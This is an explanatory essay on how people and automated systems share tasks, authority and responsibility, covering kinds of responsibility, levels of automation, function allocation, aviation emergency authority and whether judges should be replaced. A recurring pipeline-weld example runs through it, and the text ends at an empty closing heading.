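# How people and automated systems share decisions and responsibility

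## What is divided when a machine helps decide

When software inspects a part, scores a loan application or recommends a treatment, people and machines share a decision. Engineers, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers studied how to divide the work, and who answers for the result, long before current AI. One of the best-known rules on the subject reportedly comes from a slide in a 1979 internal IBM training course, which stated that "a computer can never be held accountable" and must therefore never make a management decision. The evidence for this origin is thin. In the blog post *A computer can never be held accountable*, Willison (2025) traced the image to a Twitter user who shared it in February 2017 and later wrote that a flood had destroyed the original. IBM's archivists searched for the presentation and did not find it.

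Practice has moved a long way from the rule. In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association), the philosopher Trystan Goetze lists systems for predictive policing, screening résumés, allocating healthcare and estimating pupils' grades. In *AI decision-making*, on IBM's own website, Bonderud quotes the 1979 line but expects that companies will "almost certainly" use AI for some management decisions, and advises them to keep a person involved.

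### Task, authority and responsibility

The slide's premise is about responsibility, meaning who answers for a choice, while its conclusion is about authority, the power to put a choice into effect or stop it. Neither covers the task, which is the work of arriving at the choice. A company could follow the slide fully and still have a computer do all the calculation behind a plan to close a factory, as long as a manager signed the plan.

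The conclusion follows from the premise only if we also assume that only someone who can answer for a choice should have the power to make it. That assumption is less obvious than it looks. A shopkeeper who lets software reorder stock overnight gives it authority over each order but keeps responsibility for all of them, and few people would object. The assumption is more convincing when the stakes are higher and when the person who answers for the choice knows less about what the machine is doing.

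Authority also exists at different levels. A bank clerk may be allowed to overrule a program on a single loan but have no say over the score at which the program refuses applicants. Someone else in the bank sets that score, and although they change it far less often than clerks overrule the program, each change has a much larger effect.

People divided tasks, authority and responsibility among themselves before they divided them with machines. A junior lawyer drafts a contract, a partner signs it, and the firm pays if a clause turns out to be negligent. A machine cannot take a full share. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) hold that an AI system can have tasks and cause events but cannot have legal or moral duties. No legal system treats AI systems as legal persons, although a legislature could change that. The claim about moral duties is a philosophical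 position. Porter and colleagues base it on the claim that AI systems cannot choose to act otherwise than they do, while other philosophers point to a lack of consciousness or understanding. If Porter and colleagues are right, a company can give a machine a task, and can give it authority by letting its output take effect, but legal and moral responsibility remain with people and institutions.

### Four kinds of responsibility

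"Responsible" has several meanings, and people often slip from one to another when they argue about automation. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated these meanings in 1968 with a story about a ship's captain, which Deborah Johnson retells in the encyclopedia article *Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard, got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, and a court then found him criminally responsible. Writers on automation have mostly settled on four kinds of responsibility derived from Hart's list: role, causal, legal and moral. The captain had all four, but each can also occur alone.

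Role responsibility consists of the duties attached to a person's position. A lifeguard has it even on a day when nobody gets into difficulty and there is no harm to have caused, to pay for or to be blamed for. Problems with these duties can arise before any accident happens. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI, mentions duties that nobody assigned, that two parties both hold, or that nobody communicated.

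Causal responsibility is how far a person's own contribution determined the outcome. In one of Johnson's examples, a person presses a button without knowing that it will set off a bomb. If he is a passer-by with no duties at the site and no reason for suspicion, he is causally responsible for the explosion but not responsible in any other sense. Porter and colleagues use a yes-or-no test, under which anything counts as a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for the result. This test is useful to an accident investigator who wants a complete list of causes. With automation, though, nearly everyone involved passes it, from the programmer to the person who pressed "approve", so it is more informative to ask how much difference each of them made.

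Legal responsibility is liability to be punished or ordered to pay compensation. An employer can bear it for a van driver's crash even after choosing, training and supervising the driver with care, because courts can hold employers liable for wrongs that their employees commit (vicarious liability). The driver had the duty to watch the road, made the mistake and was to blame. On a strict reading of the yes-or-no test, sending the van out makes the employer a cause too, but the employer contributed very little to this crash.

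Moral responsibility is the kind of responsibility that makes it appropriate to blame or praise a person. Suppose a walker sees a stranger drowning, could help at no risk, and walks on, and then somebody else pulls the stranger out unharmed. The walker neglected no job duty, injured nobody and, in a country whose law imposes no general duty of rescue, is not legally liable, but still deserves blame for walking on.

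Porter and colleagues set more demanding conditions for blame over an outcome. The person must have been a cause of it, been able in practice to choose otherwise, been able to foresee the consequences, and fallen short of a duty or an ordinary standard of care. Knowing whose job it was or who operated the machine is therefore not enough to establish who deserves blame. Some philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a machine's behaviour leaves nobody with enough control or foresight.

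### Four stages, and a thousand welds

Suppose an engineer must approve or repair each of 1,000 welds on a new pipeline. Software has examined an image of every weld and marked some as cracked. A needless repair wastes money and time, while a cracked weld that goes into service may leak or burst.

The decision has several parts, so neither the software nor the engineer makes all of it. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying the action out. Each stage can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, a scale known as levels of automation, and the level can differ between stages of the same system. On the pipeline, a scanner gathers the images, the software analyses them, the engineer chooses between approval and repair, and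 welders do the repairs. At a different site, people might take the images by hand, or a robot might grind out and refill every weld that the engineer rejects.

The scheme dates from before machine learning was common and is still used. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) applies its four stages to current AI systems, including an arrangement in which AI does the analysis and a person makes the decision. Whether these roles are really separate depends on what the analysis gives the person, because an AI system can easily go from analysing to choosing without anyone noticing.

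### Prediction and evaluation

Inspecting welds involves both a prediction about whether a weld is cracked and an evaluation of how many false alarms one missed crack is worth. The evaluation can't be determined from any image of a weld.

The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) define the distinction formally in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*. A decision-maker chooses an action x, whose payoff u(x, θ) also depends on θ, a state of the world that they cannot observe directly. Prediction supplies probabilities for θ. Somebody must separately work out u, the worth of each action in each state. Agrawal and colleagues call this "judgment", but "evaluation" is less ambiguous, because people also call a machine's classification or score an automated judgement. The best action is the one with the highest average payoff under the predicted probabilities.

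In one of their examples, a program analyzing a scan of a patient's liver might report a 66.6% chance that a mass is benign and a 33.3% chance that it is malignant. To decide whether to do a biopsy or leave the patient alone, a doctor must also weigh the harm of an unnecessary procedure against the harm of an untreated cancer.

Suppose a weld has probability p of being cracked, and missing a crack does as much harm as k needless repairs. Measured in needless repairs, the expected loss is p × k if the engineer approves the weld and 1 − p if the engineer repairs it. Repair is therefore better when p × k is larger than 1 − p, or when p is above 1/(k + 1). If a missed crack is as bad as 99 needless repairs, the engineer should repair every weld with more than a 1% chance of a crack. If it is as bad as nine, the threshold rises to 10%. Given the same image and the same predicted 4% chance of a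 crack, the engineer would repair the weld under the first threshold and approve it under the second.

The sum also runs backwards, from a threshold to the evaluation inside it. Anyone who has the software mark welds at 50% has priced a missed crack at one needless repair, whether or not they thought of it that way. A pipeline company that leaves the supplier's default setting alone has accepted the supplier's price. Some sites might choose the threshold by another route, for instance by marking only as many welds as the repair crew can handle in a week, and then the size of the crew fixes the price of a missed crack. (All this takes the probabilities at face value. If far more than 4 in 100 of the welds scored at 4% are really cracked, the threshold implies a different price from the one on paper.)

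A program that displays "4%" only analyzes, while one that displays "cracked" or "sound" has also applied a threshold, which is part of choosing. An engineer who sees only "cracked" or "sound" receives another person's evaluation along with the prediction, usually without being told so.

Agrawal and colleagues show in their model that evaluation alone can change a decision. An engineer who learns that the line passes under a school may repair a 4% weld that would have passed in open country. Agrawal and colleagues also assumed that only people can do this evaluation, which reflected the AI of 2018. An engineer can now ask a language model to propose a value for k and get a reasoned answer, but somebody still has to exercise the authority to adopt it.

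### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and regulators describe a person's place in an automated process by its relation to a "loop" of sensing, choosing and acting. A person is in the loop if nothing happens until that person approves. A person is on the loop if the machine proceeds unless the person stops it. People are out of the loop if the machine proceeds and nobody is placed to stop the individual action. (Psychologists use "out of the loop" in another sense too, for a supervisor who has lost track of what the machine is doing. By that usage someone can be in the loop on paper and out of it in fact.)

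On the pipeline, the engineer is in the loop if no weld enters service without the engineer's signature. If the software releases unmarked welds at the end of each shift unless the engineer puts a hold on them, the engineer is on the loop for those welds and may well remain in the loop for the marked ones. If the software releases welds directly and the engineer sees only a monthly failure rate, nobody is in or on the loop for any single weld. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls the engineer's position in that last arrangement "over the loop", which means setting objectives and reviewing aggregate performance.

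These terms describe the person's authority, but not how much of the task the person does or whether they have the time and information to use that authority well. The main difference between the terms is what happens when the person does not respond. A day's inattention delays the pipeline if the engineer is in the loop, but lets welds through without the engineer's review if the engineer is on the loop.

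The terms also depend on what counts as one action. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats in-the-loop approval as impossible for AI agents (programs that plan and carry out long tasks) if a person has to approve each action. That is right if every step counts as an action, since there can be thousands of steps, but a person can approve larger units of work instead. For an agent that repeatedly edits software, tests it and tries again in an isolated environment, *The Ineliminable Anchor* counts each complete cycle as one decision and sets checkpoints accordingly. The person then gives fewer approvals, each covering more work.

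### Who holds what on the pipeline

Take the arrangement in which the engineer must sign for every weld and the pipeline company has bought the software from a supplier.

| What is divided | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Task | The scanner and software gather and analyse; the engineer chooses; welders repair |
| Authority | The engineer, over each weld; the company, over the threshold and the schedule |
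| Role responsibility | The engineer, to pass only sound welds; the company, to allow enough time and choose a suitable tool; the supplier, to test it and disclose its error rates |
| Causal responsibility | Shared, in proportions that depend on how much each party's conduct changed the outcome |
| Legal responsibility | Depends on the country and the contracts: possibly the company, the supplier, or the engineer if negligent |
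| Moral responsibility | Any person or institution that meets the conditions for blame; never the software |

The first three rows can be filled in before work starts, but the others depend on what happens. For example, an engineer with the same role and the same signature can contribute a lot or very little to the approval of a weld that later leaks. If the software marked the weld as cracked and the engineer looked at the image and overruled the mark, the engineer's contribution was large. If the software left the weld unmarked, the engineer may have signed for it in a batch with several hundred others. That signature was still necessary, but an engineer who signs for everything unmarked adds almost nothing to what the software and its threshold have already settled.

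Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, give several reasons why a person's role can exceed their causal contribution. The person may lack the authority that the role requires, as when the engineer is responsible for the welds but only a site manager can delay the schedule. The system may be too opaque to supervise, as when the engineer gets marks without images or scores. Or the person may have full authority but little influence, because chance and the machine's behaviour determine most outcomes. They note that the law may still hold the person fully responsible.

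Whether the engineer deserves blame for the batch signature depends on what the engineer could have done. Porter and colleagues require that anyone who holds a duty be practically able to carry it out. An engineer with one eight-hour shift for 1,000 welds has just under 29 seconds for each, and the company set that schedule.

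## Dividing tasks by ability, or designing one joint system

Engineers use the term function allocation for deciding which tasks in a system go to people and which to machines. The oldest answer is that each task should go to whichever of the two does it better. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on how to design a system of air navigation and traffic control for the United States, in which he and nine co-authors compared people with the machines of the day. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint all eleven entries, which come to this:

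| People did better at | Machines of 1951 did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting small amounts of light or sound | Responding fast to control signals and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing all of it |
| Storing a great deal of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
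| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Read literally, this means designers should automate whatever the machine does better and leave the rest to the person. But Fitts and his co-authors warned that nobody could foresee what later machines would do, and they recognised that cost, training and the need to maintain skills also affect the choice. Designers nevertheless used the list as a rule. De Winter and Dodou cite a 1997 review which found that the list and its variants were still the most widely used method of function allocation.

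The rule is hard to apply to the pipeline images. Spotting a crack in one image means perceiving a pattern, which Fitts credited to people, but spotting cracks in 1,000 images is also a repetitive, routine task, which he credited to machines. Most jobs need several of the abilities on his list at once, so two careful designers could start from the same list and disagree about whether a person or a machine should look at the images.

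Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes two other common strategies for dividing work, neither of which involves comparing the abilities of people and machines. Some designers automate everything they can and leave the rest to people, while others automate only where a machine costs less than a worker. In both cases, designers don't consider the people who get the leftover tasks, and Inagaki warns that operators may not be sure which functions are theirs.

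### From two answers to ten levels

Fitts's comparison has only two options for each task: a person does it or a machine does it. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles, described eight levels between these two.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person does it all |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
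| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it |
| 10 | Acts alone and ignores the person |

The person is in the loop up to level 5, on the loop at level 6, and out of the loop from level 7 upwards. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) therefore treats the scale as mainly about authority, and much less about how the person and the machine might work together.

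Each of the four stages that Parasuraman and colleagues separated can have its own level on this scale. For the pipeline, gathering and analysis both rate high because the scanner and the software need almost no help. If the software marks a weld as cracked and the engineer then decides what to do, the choice is at level 4. Manual repair is at level 1. If the company moves the engineer from in the loop to on the loop for unmarked welds, the choice for those welds moves to level 6 and the other three stages stay the same. A single automation level for the whole pipeline would hide this change.

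Automating an early stage can shape a decision that people still make entirely themselves. Inagaki's example is an engine fire during take-off. The sensors may detect the fire at once, but on some aircraft the bell does not ring until the aircraft has climbed to about 400 feet, or until about 25 seconds after it reaches the speed at which the pilots must commit to flying. The alarm's designers have therefore settled in advance what the pilots will know when they make each choice.

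A committee of the US National Research Council debated how high each level of automation should be in new air traffic control systems. It favoured automating the gathering and analysis of information heavily and leaving most decisions to human controllers. Parasuraman and colleagues would judge any such proposal first by how it affects the workload, grasp of the situation, complacency and skills of the people involved.

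### Objections to dividing by ability

In 1963 the psychologist Nehemiah Jordan accepted all the facts in the existing versions of the list but rejected how designers used them. To compare a person with a machine, a designer has to describe the person's work in terms that also fit a machine. But once the designer has described a task that exactly, an engineer can usually build a machine to do it better, so the comparison tends to end with the machine replacing the person. Jordan preferred to ask how people and machines complement each other, since people are flexible but inconsistent and machines are consistent but inflexible.

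Fitts had noticed the same paradox by 1962, when he called his own attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading". De Winter and Dodou reply that the list never reduced people to machines, because it included human abilities that nobody could describe mechanically, such as inductive reasoning. Their reply is less convincing now that machine-learning software can do tasks nobody has described exactly, such as finding cracks after training on thousands of labelled images.

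Harold Price raised a more practical objection in 1985. Methods of this kind need data on how well people perform under the conditions of the new design, and Price thought that such data did not exist and "probably never will". The objection now applies only to the human side of the comparison. A pipeline company can measure the software's error rate in an afternoon by running it on welds whose condition is already known. It is much harder to measure how many cracks a particular engineer misses in these images during the seventh hour of a shift, with the software's marks already on the screen.

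Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, thought that better data would not help lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at" (MABA-MABA). These lists assume that a machine can replace a person in one task and leave the rest of the work unchanged, which critics call the substitution myth. In Dekker and Woods's view, automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines.

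Inagaki discusses the example of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, a task that used to be the driver's. When a third car cuts in between the two, the driver has to know whether the system has detected the new car or is still following the old one. A driver who wrongly assumes it has detected the new car may wait for braking that never comes. This task didn't exist before the system took over distance-keeping, so designers could not have assigned it by comparing the abilities of driver and machine.

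This objection weakens the literal reading of Fitts more than it does the model of stages and levels. Parasuraman and colleagues opened their paper by observing that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", and they offered the model as a way to choose automation with those changes in mind.

To be useful in that way, levels have to predict something. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that they do in complex work. A 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments and reported that performance, workload and awareness varied with the degree of automation. Only four of the 18 included any non-students. Jamieson and Skraaning added a then unpublished experiment of their own with licensed nuclear operators to those four, and compared the correlations between the degree of automation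 and routine performance of the main task. A value of 1 would mean that performance always rose with automation, and −1 that it always fell. The five values were −0.816, 0, 0, 1 and 0.

The results vary strikingly, but the zeros are weaker evidence than they look. The method ranked two conditions as different only when the difference was statistically significant, so an experiment too small to detect an effect would also produce a zero. The nuclear experiment did find one large effect. Contrary to common expectation, operators were more aware of the situation when the procedures were more automated. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that levels may predict well for simple work that a student can learn in a few hours.

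Practitioners also disagree about whether fixed levels of automation are useful. Several airlines wrote policies around them and later abandoned them, because pilots combine the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions in ways that cannot be ranked from less to more automated. At a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody did. The car industry, however, has adopted a scale of six levels for automated driving, though the scale leaves out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance. Levels seem to work tolerably as a vocabulary for who may stop what, but there is little evidence that they predict how skilled people will perform.

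To understand why the list has lasted, De Winter and Dodou propose judging it as a scientific theory meant to explain the choices designers have already made. It does well by that standard because it is simple, applies to many kinds of work, and captures what they regard as the main regularity of automation, that designers automate a function when a machine does it better. Most of the detailed models that followed cover only a narrow setting, and some need elaborate calculations even for simple tasks. They also point out that the 1951 report already contained several points its critics later made. For instance, it advised "great caution" in assuming that people can monitor a complex machine and take over when it breaks down, a difficulty that Lisanne Bainbridge made famous in 1983 as one of the ironies of automation.

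This explains the list's popularity better than it answers the objections. A theory of what other designers did cannot settle what a designer at a new plant should automate. We would also expect the same regularity if companies simply automated whatever was possible or cheap, since routine work has usually been both. But de Winter and Dodou fairly complain that engineers can rarely use theories of complementarity to decide whether to automate a given function. Dekker and Woods would replace "who does what" with the question "How do we make them get along together?", but somebody still has to turn that question into a design.

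### Person and machine as one system

The alternative is nearly as old as Fitts's list. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider published *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, for which he had recorded how he spent his working hours. He found that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, for example by finding data and plotting graphs. He proposed a partnership in which people would set goals, frame hypotheses and judge results, while a computer did the routine work. This division looks a lot like Fitts's, but Licklider added constant exchange between person and computer, with the computer helping on a problem that the person had not yet finished formulating. He did not expect the partnership to be permanent, and guessed that it might last 15 years, though he said the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

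In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), Woods defined a cognitive system as one that uses knowledge about itself and its surroundings to plan and modify its actions in pursuit of goals. A person is such a system, some software may be another, and the two together can form a joint cognitive system. Designers should then judge the performance of the pair, which Woods said should exceed what either could achieve alone. Many real pairs do not meet this standard.

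Woods bases his argument on an imaginary but typical expert program. The program asks the user for data and proposes a solution, which the user accepts or rejects. The designers have concentrated on the program and left the user two jobs, gathering data and filtering out bad answers. Researchers knew very little about how well people filter. Users could protect themselves by solving the whole problem separately and comparing answers, but then they would duplicate the program's work, and a partner with different knowledge might catch different mistakes. Woods quotes a description of an engineer whose program lays out a computer chip and stops with five wires unconnected. The engineer doesn't know why the program put things where it did, and has to rethink the layout from the beginning.

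The same arrangement produces what Woods called the responsibility-authority double bind. The user is responsible for the outcome and, in principle, has the authority to override the program. In practice the user can only accept or reject its output, and doing either habitually leads to errors. Some users find reasons to distrust the program and reject everything, while others never override it because the consequences of wrongly doing so would be too serious for them. People who refer a problem to a human specialist usually avoid this bind because they hand over authority and responsibility together.

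A sensible engineer can end up in the double bind. Suppose the company counts a missed crack as nine needless repairs, which puts its threshold for repairing a weld at a 10% chance of a crack. The software marks a weld as cracked, but the engineer studies the image and puts the chance at 2%, so approving the weld is the right choice for the company. If the weld then leaks, however, the records will show that the engineer overruled a warning. Suppose the engineer expects to be dismissed for that, and would find it as bad as being responsible for 199 needless repairs. The engineer's personal threshold is then 1 in 200, or 0.5%, so the engineer sends the weld for repair despite having the authority to overrule the software.

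Woods wanted the machine to supply evidence and criticism instead of finished answers. For example, a program might warn that the user's plan skips a necessary step, or show its likely side effects. He drew partly on studies from 1980 of advisers who helped university computer users. In the unsatisfactory sessions, the adviser asked for some facts, thought for a while and announced a solution, much like the imaginary program. In the better ones, the adviser and the user both helped work out what the problem was. These findings are suggestive, though a university help desk is very different from a pipeline. Better advice alone also wouldn't free the engineer from the double bind. Even with a score and a highlighted region to reason from, the engineer will hesitate to overrule a warning if the company punishes doing so and ignores needless repairs.

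Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues turned the joint-system idea into a design procedure, in *Coactive Design* (2014), which they developed through work on robots. For each piece of work, designers ask who could do it, who could help, and what each party would need from the other. Each should be able to observe what the other is doing, predict what it will do next, and redirect it. The emphasis on prediction has a precedent in Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, who argue that all teamwork depends on it. For the pipeline, a coactive design might include the following:

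| | Engineer | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Sees the image, the score and the region behind the score | Logs which images the engineer has opened |
| Predict | Knows where the software does badly, for instance on thin-walled pipe | Estimates from the backlog when the engineer will run out of time |
| Redirect | Orders a new scan, or changes the threshold for one stretch of pipe | Returns a doubtful weld for another look |

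A chart of who does what would reduce all of this to "software analyses, engineer chooses". The procedure partly answers de Winter and Dodou's complaint, because an engineer can build and test each of these features. It costs more to design, and the right-hand column involves watching people at work, which they may well resent. It also does not settle how much to automate, so designers still need some comparison of abilities to get started.

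### Trading control, and the last word in an emergency

A division of tasks based on a list or chart can change over time. Airline pilots usually control both the course and the climb during take-off, may hand the climb to automation soon afterwards, and often hand over both while cruising. They may take either back for the landing. Inagaki calls this trading control and distinguishes it from sharing control, in which a person and a machine work on the same function at the same time, as with power steering.

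With adaptable automation, the person decides when control shifts between person and system, while with adaptive automation the system changes its own behaviour according to something it measures, such as altitude, traffic or the operator's workload. Sheridan (2014), in *Automation as alien*, draws this distinction and notes that aviation uses almost entirely the adaptable kind. The argument for adaptive automation is that people who badly need help have little attention left to ask for it.

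Laboratory results are mixed on whether the person or the computer should decide when to switch automation on. Hancock and colleagues found in 1991 that people managed one of several simultaneous tasks more efficiently when they chose when to bring in automation. Harris and colleagues found in 1993 that tired participants were less likely to switch the automation on even when they were supposed to, and in 1994 that switching by the computer might work better when workload rose abruptly. Researchers who passed a tracking task back and forth at intervals of 15, 30 or 60 seconds found that excessively short cycles disrupted performance.

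The hardest case is an emergency that leaves no time for discussion. If an engine fails during take-off, the pilot should stop if the aircraft is below a critical speed, known as V1, and continue if it has reached that speed. The pilot has only a second or two to notice the alert, interpret it, decide and begin to brake. Inagaki modelled the expected loss from wrong and late decisions, allowing for false alarms and for pilots who cannot tell whether an alarm is genuine. He concluded that the pilot should have authority well below V1 and the computer should have it very close to V1 if the pilot might hesitate. Between those speeds, who should have authority depends on the situation. A display that shows "go" or "abort" instead of "engine failure" would save the pilot from having to interpret the alert, but in experiments by Inagaki, Takae and Moray, decisions were less accurate with the improved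 display alone than when authority could pass between pilot and computer.

Some combat aircraft already work this way. A system warns the pilot of an imminent collision with the ground, then takes over and pulls the aircraft up if the pilot does not respond. Inagaki also thinks an automatic device could have prevented the 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia, where the crew tried to climb away from a mountain at full thrust with the speed brakes still extended.

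A 1994 accident at Nagoya, Japan, shows the danger of giving machines final authority too freely. A pilot who was trying to land had unintentionally instructed the autopilot to abandon the landing, and did not cancel the instruction correctly. When the pilot pushed the aircraft down, the autopilot, working as designed, responded with a stronger command to climb. The pilot pushed harder, and the aircraft crashed.

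The argument for letting a machine overrule a person is therefore strongest where time is very short, the sensors are reliable and the right action follows from a clear rule. Sheridan doubts that designers can often define such a window or say how long the machine should wait before it acts. Even then, the best level of automation depends on the designers' goal. In simulations of an emergency procedure at a nuclear plant, Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki found that level 6 gave the fastest completion and level 7 the lowest mental workload. Few of these considerations apply to the pipeline, where an engineer in doubt can leave a weld out of service until the next day.

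### Can any list last?

Dividing tasks by ability requires knowing what the machine does well, and designing a joint system requires knowing when it will fail. Both are difficult with current AI because its strengths are so uneven. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The same five solved an average of 85.8% of the families when solving one meant getting every variant right on all four tries.

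Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with these than with text. The 73% is a share of the errors, so it does not mean that models misread most images. Kelly and colleagues also built the test from questions that at least one model had already failed, so it is useful for finding weaknesses but does not reliably show how common they are.

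*FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial judgement, complicates the case for leaving patterns of light to people, as Fitts did. On questions about real images that depended on whether objects lay within a given distance, people were right 71.3% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 85.6%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, on a low-effort setting, 80.6%. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is only indicative. Still, a model can judge distances better than most people and miscount the mugs on a table, so "vision" is too broad an entry for any list. Neither test shows whether detecting hairline cracks is more like counting mugs or judging distances.

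Cummings looked for a more durable way to divide the work. She ranked tasks by difficulty, from practised skills to following rules to applying knowledge and expertise, and argued that people should take a larger part as uncertainty grows. On her view, a machine can keep an aircraft level, but an experienced pilot should decide whether to ditch it in a river. This principle has held up better than the facts she applied it to. In 2014 she wrote that computer vision lagged far behind human sight in many respects, which is no longer true in all of them.

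Newer lists go out of date faster. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) list several areas where people keep an advantage, including long tasks that demand high reliability, unfamiliar problems, knowing when one is wrong, and physical work. For unfamiliar problems, they cite ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles on which leading systems scored under 5% in 2025. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test, as quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. Margondai and colleagues had expected something like this and called their paper a snapshot "with a stated expiry".

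In one reported comparison on research-engineering tasks, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours. Those agents are no longer current, so the figures may not hold today. It is still difficult to list which tasks people do better and which machines do better, because the answer for an entry such as "research engineering" can depend on the time allowed.

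The machine side of Fitts's table has also become less accurate. Sheridan calls the list "well out of date" because sensors and computers have overtaken people in many of the abilities it listed as human strengths. But the list also included repetitive, routine tasks among the strengths of machines, and Jordan assumed that machines perform consistently. Many current models do not. The best five in Kelly and colleagues' test could solve every family of questions within four tries, but could not be relied on to solve each one every time.

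Inconsistency of this kind is also a problem for joint design, because coactive design depends on each party being able to predict the other. An engineer can learn to watch for a program's errors on thin-walled pipe, but it is far harder to predict when the program will succeed on one image and fail on a near copy. Coactive design still has one advantage over a list of abilities, because the means of observing and redirecting the software remain useful when its strengths change.

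Industry still uses allocation. *Function Allocation* (2025), a conference paper from Idaho National Laboratory, reviews the Fitts list and its successors to find techniques that suit modern nuclear plants. It starts with whether full automation is mandatory, for instance for safety, and whether it is achievable. It moves on to dividing the work only if the answer to either question is no. Whether full automation is achievable can change with every new model.

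A general list of what people and machines do better is therefore unlikely to last, but a local one can be useful as long as somebody updates it. The pipeline company could keep a set of welds that it has cut open to establish their condition. It would test the software on their images after every update, test the engineer with and without the software's marks, and date the results.

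## Which decisions should stay with people

Suppose the pipeline company keeps such a list, and after some years the software is more accurate than the engineer on every kind of weld. Hardly anyone would object if the company then let the software pass or fail the welds, but many people would object if a court replaced its judges on similar evidence. They may doubt the machine's accuracy, in which case better machines would remove the objection. Or they may want something besides accuracy from a judge.

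To separate these, imagine a sentencing system that is fairer and more accurate than any judge. On average, its sentences are no longer than the judges' were. They depend less on a defendant's race or income, and fewer of the people it releases commit new crimes. But nobody can question it. It gives no reasons for a sentence, and nothing the defendant says afterwards changes it. The essay *Can Should Computers Replace Judges* starts from a similar machine, which always reaches the same decision on the same facts. The essay rules out programs that imitate judges' lapses of memory or use random numbers to imitate their discretion.

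People who want to keep human judges usually give one of four reasons: machines lack practical judgement, only people can be held accountable for a decision, courts owe defendants reasons from someone who can reconsider the decision, or punishment requires public authority.

### Deciding and choosing

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote the chatbot ELIZA in 1966 and was disturbed to find that users thought it intelligent. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* he distinguished deciding from choosing. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarises deciding as a computation that somebody can eventually program, and choosing as a product of judgement, which can include non-mathematical factors such as emotions. By this distinction, the weld software is deciding when it applies a 10% threshold, while a judge who weighs a robber's remorse against the victim's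 injuries is choosing.

The competence argument builds on this distinction. Some decisions, such as sentencing, require practical judgement, which machines don't have. These decisions should stay with people, because nobody should hand a decision to something that lacks the ability required to make it.

In *Judging Computation*, Berry (2024) quotes two claims by Weizenbaum about what machines lack. The first is that we "do not now have any ways of making computers wise" and so should not now give them tasks that demand wisdom, though that could change. The second is that computers may reach correct decisions, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept", an objection that would hold however much computers improved. According to Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025), Weizenbaum was willing to consider a computer "a kind of animal"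 but still warned against using one for human choices.

In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, the philosopher Moor (1979) replied that Weizenbaum had confused being an outsider with being incompetent. A visiting doctor may make better medical decisions than anyone in the community, and a computer that never gets infections may be very good at treating them. Moor thought that testing should determine how well a computer does any intellectual task.

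The fullest account of what machines might lack draws on Aristotle's phronesis, or practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation calls for and act on it. In *Seven Elements of Phronesis*, Koutsikouri, Hylving and colleagues (2023) divide it into awareness of what one does not know, emotions, sensory perception, lived experience, intuition, theoretical knowledge and practical know-how. A skilled emergency nurse shows the first of these by remembering that a routine case may hide something serious and continuing to listen. The researchers argue that machines have a share of the last three elements, because programs can find patterns, hold theory and follow manuals, but that they lack the other four and cannot judge wisely.

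Their paper is conceptual and includes no tests of nurses or machines. Most of the list also describes how people reach a good judgement, rather than what makes it good. A nurse's unease helps the patient because it leads to a second examination, and a program that ordered one for the same patients would help them just as much without feeling anything. Koutsikouri and colleagues want people involved in any decision that could affect human beings or society, which would cover the welds and probably the traffic lights.

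A narrower version of Weizenbaum's claim concerns incommensurable options, where neither option is better but they are not equally good. A judge may see prison and treatment that way. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues that AI agents cannot identify such cases. Ordinary algorithms have the same limitation, and people have long used them without complaint, so the paper does not conclude that people should always take over. The problem matters more with AI agents because they are more general and people supervise them less closely.

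### Forecasts and research proposals

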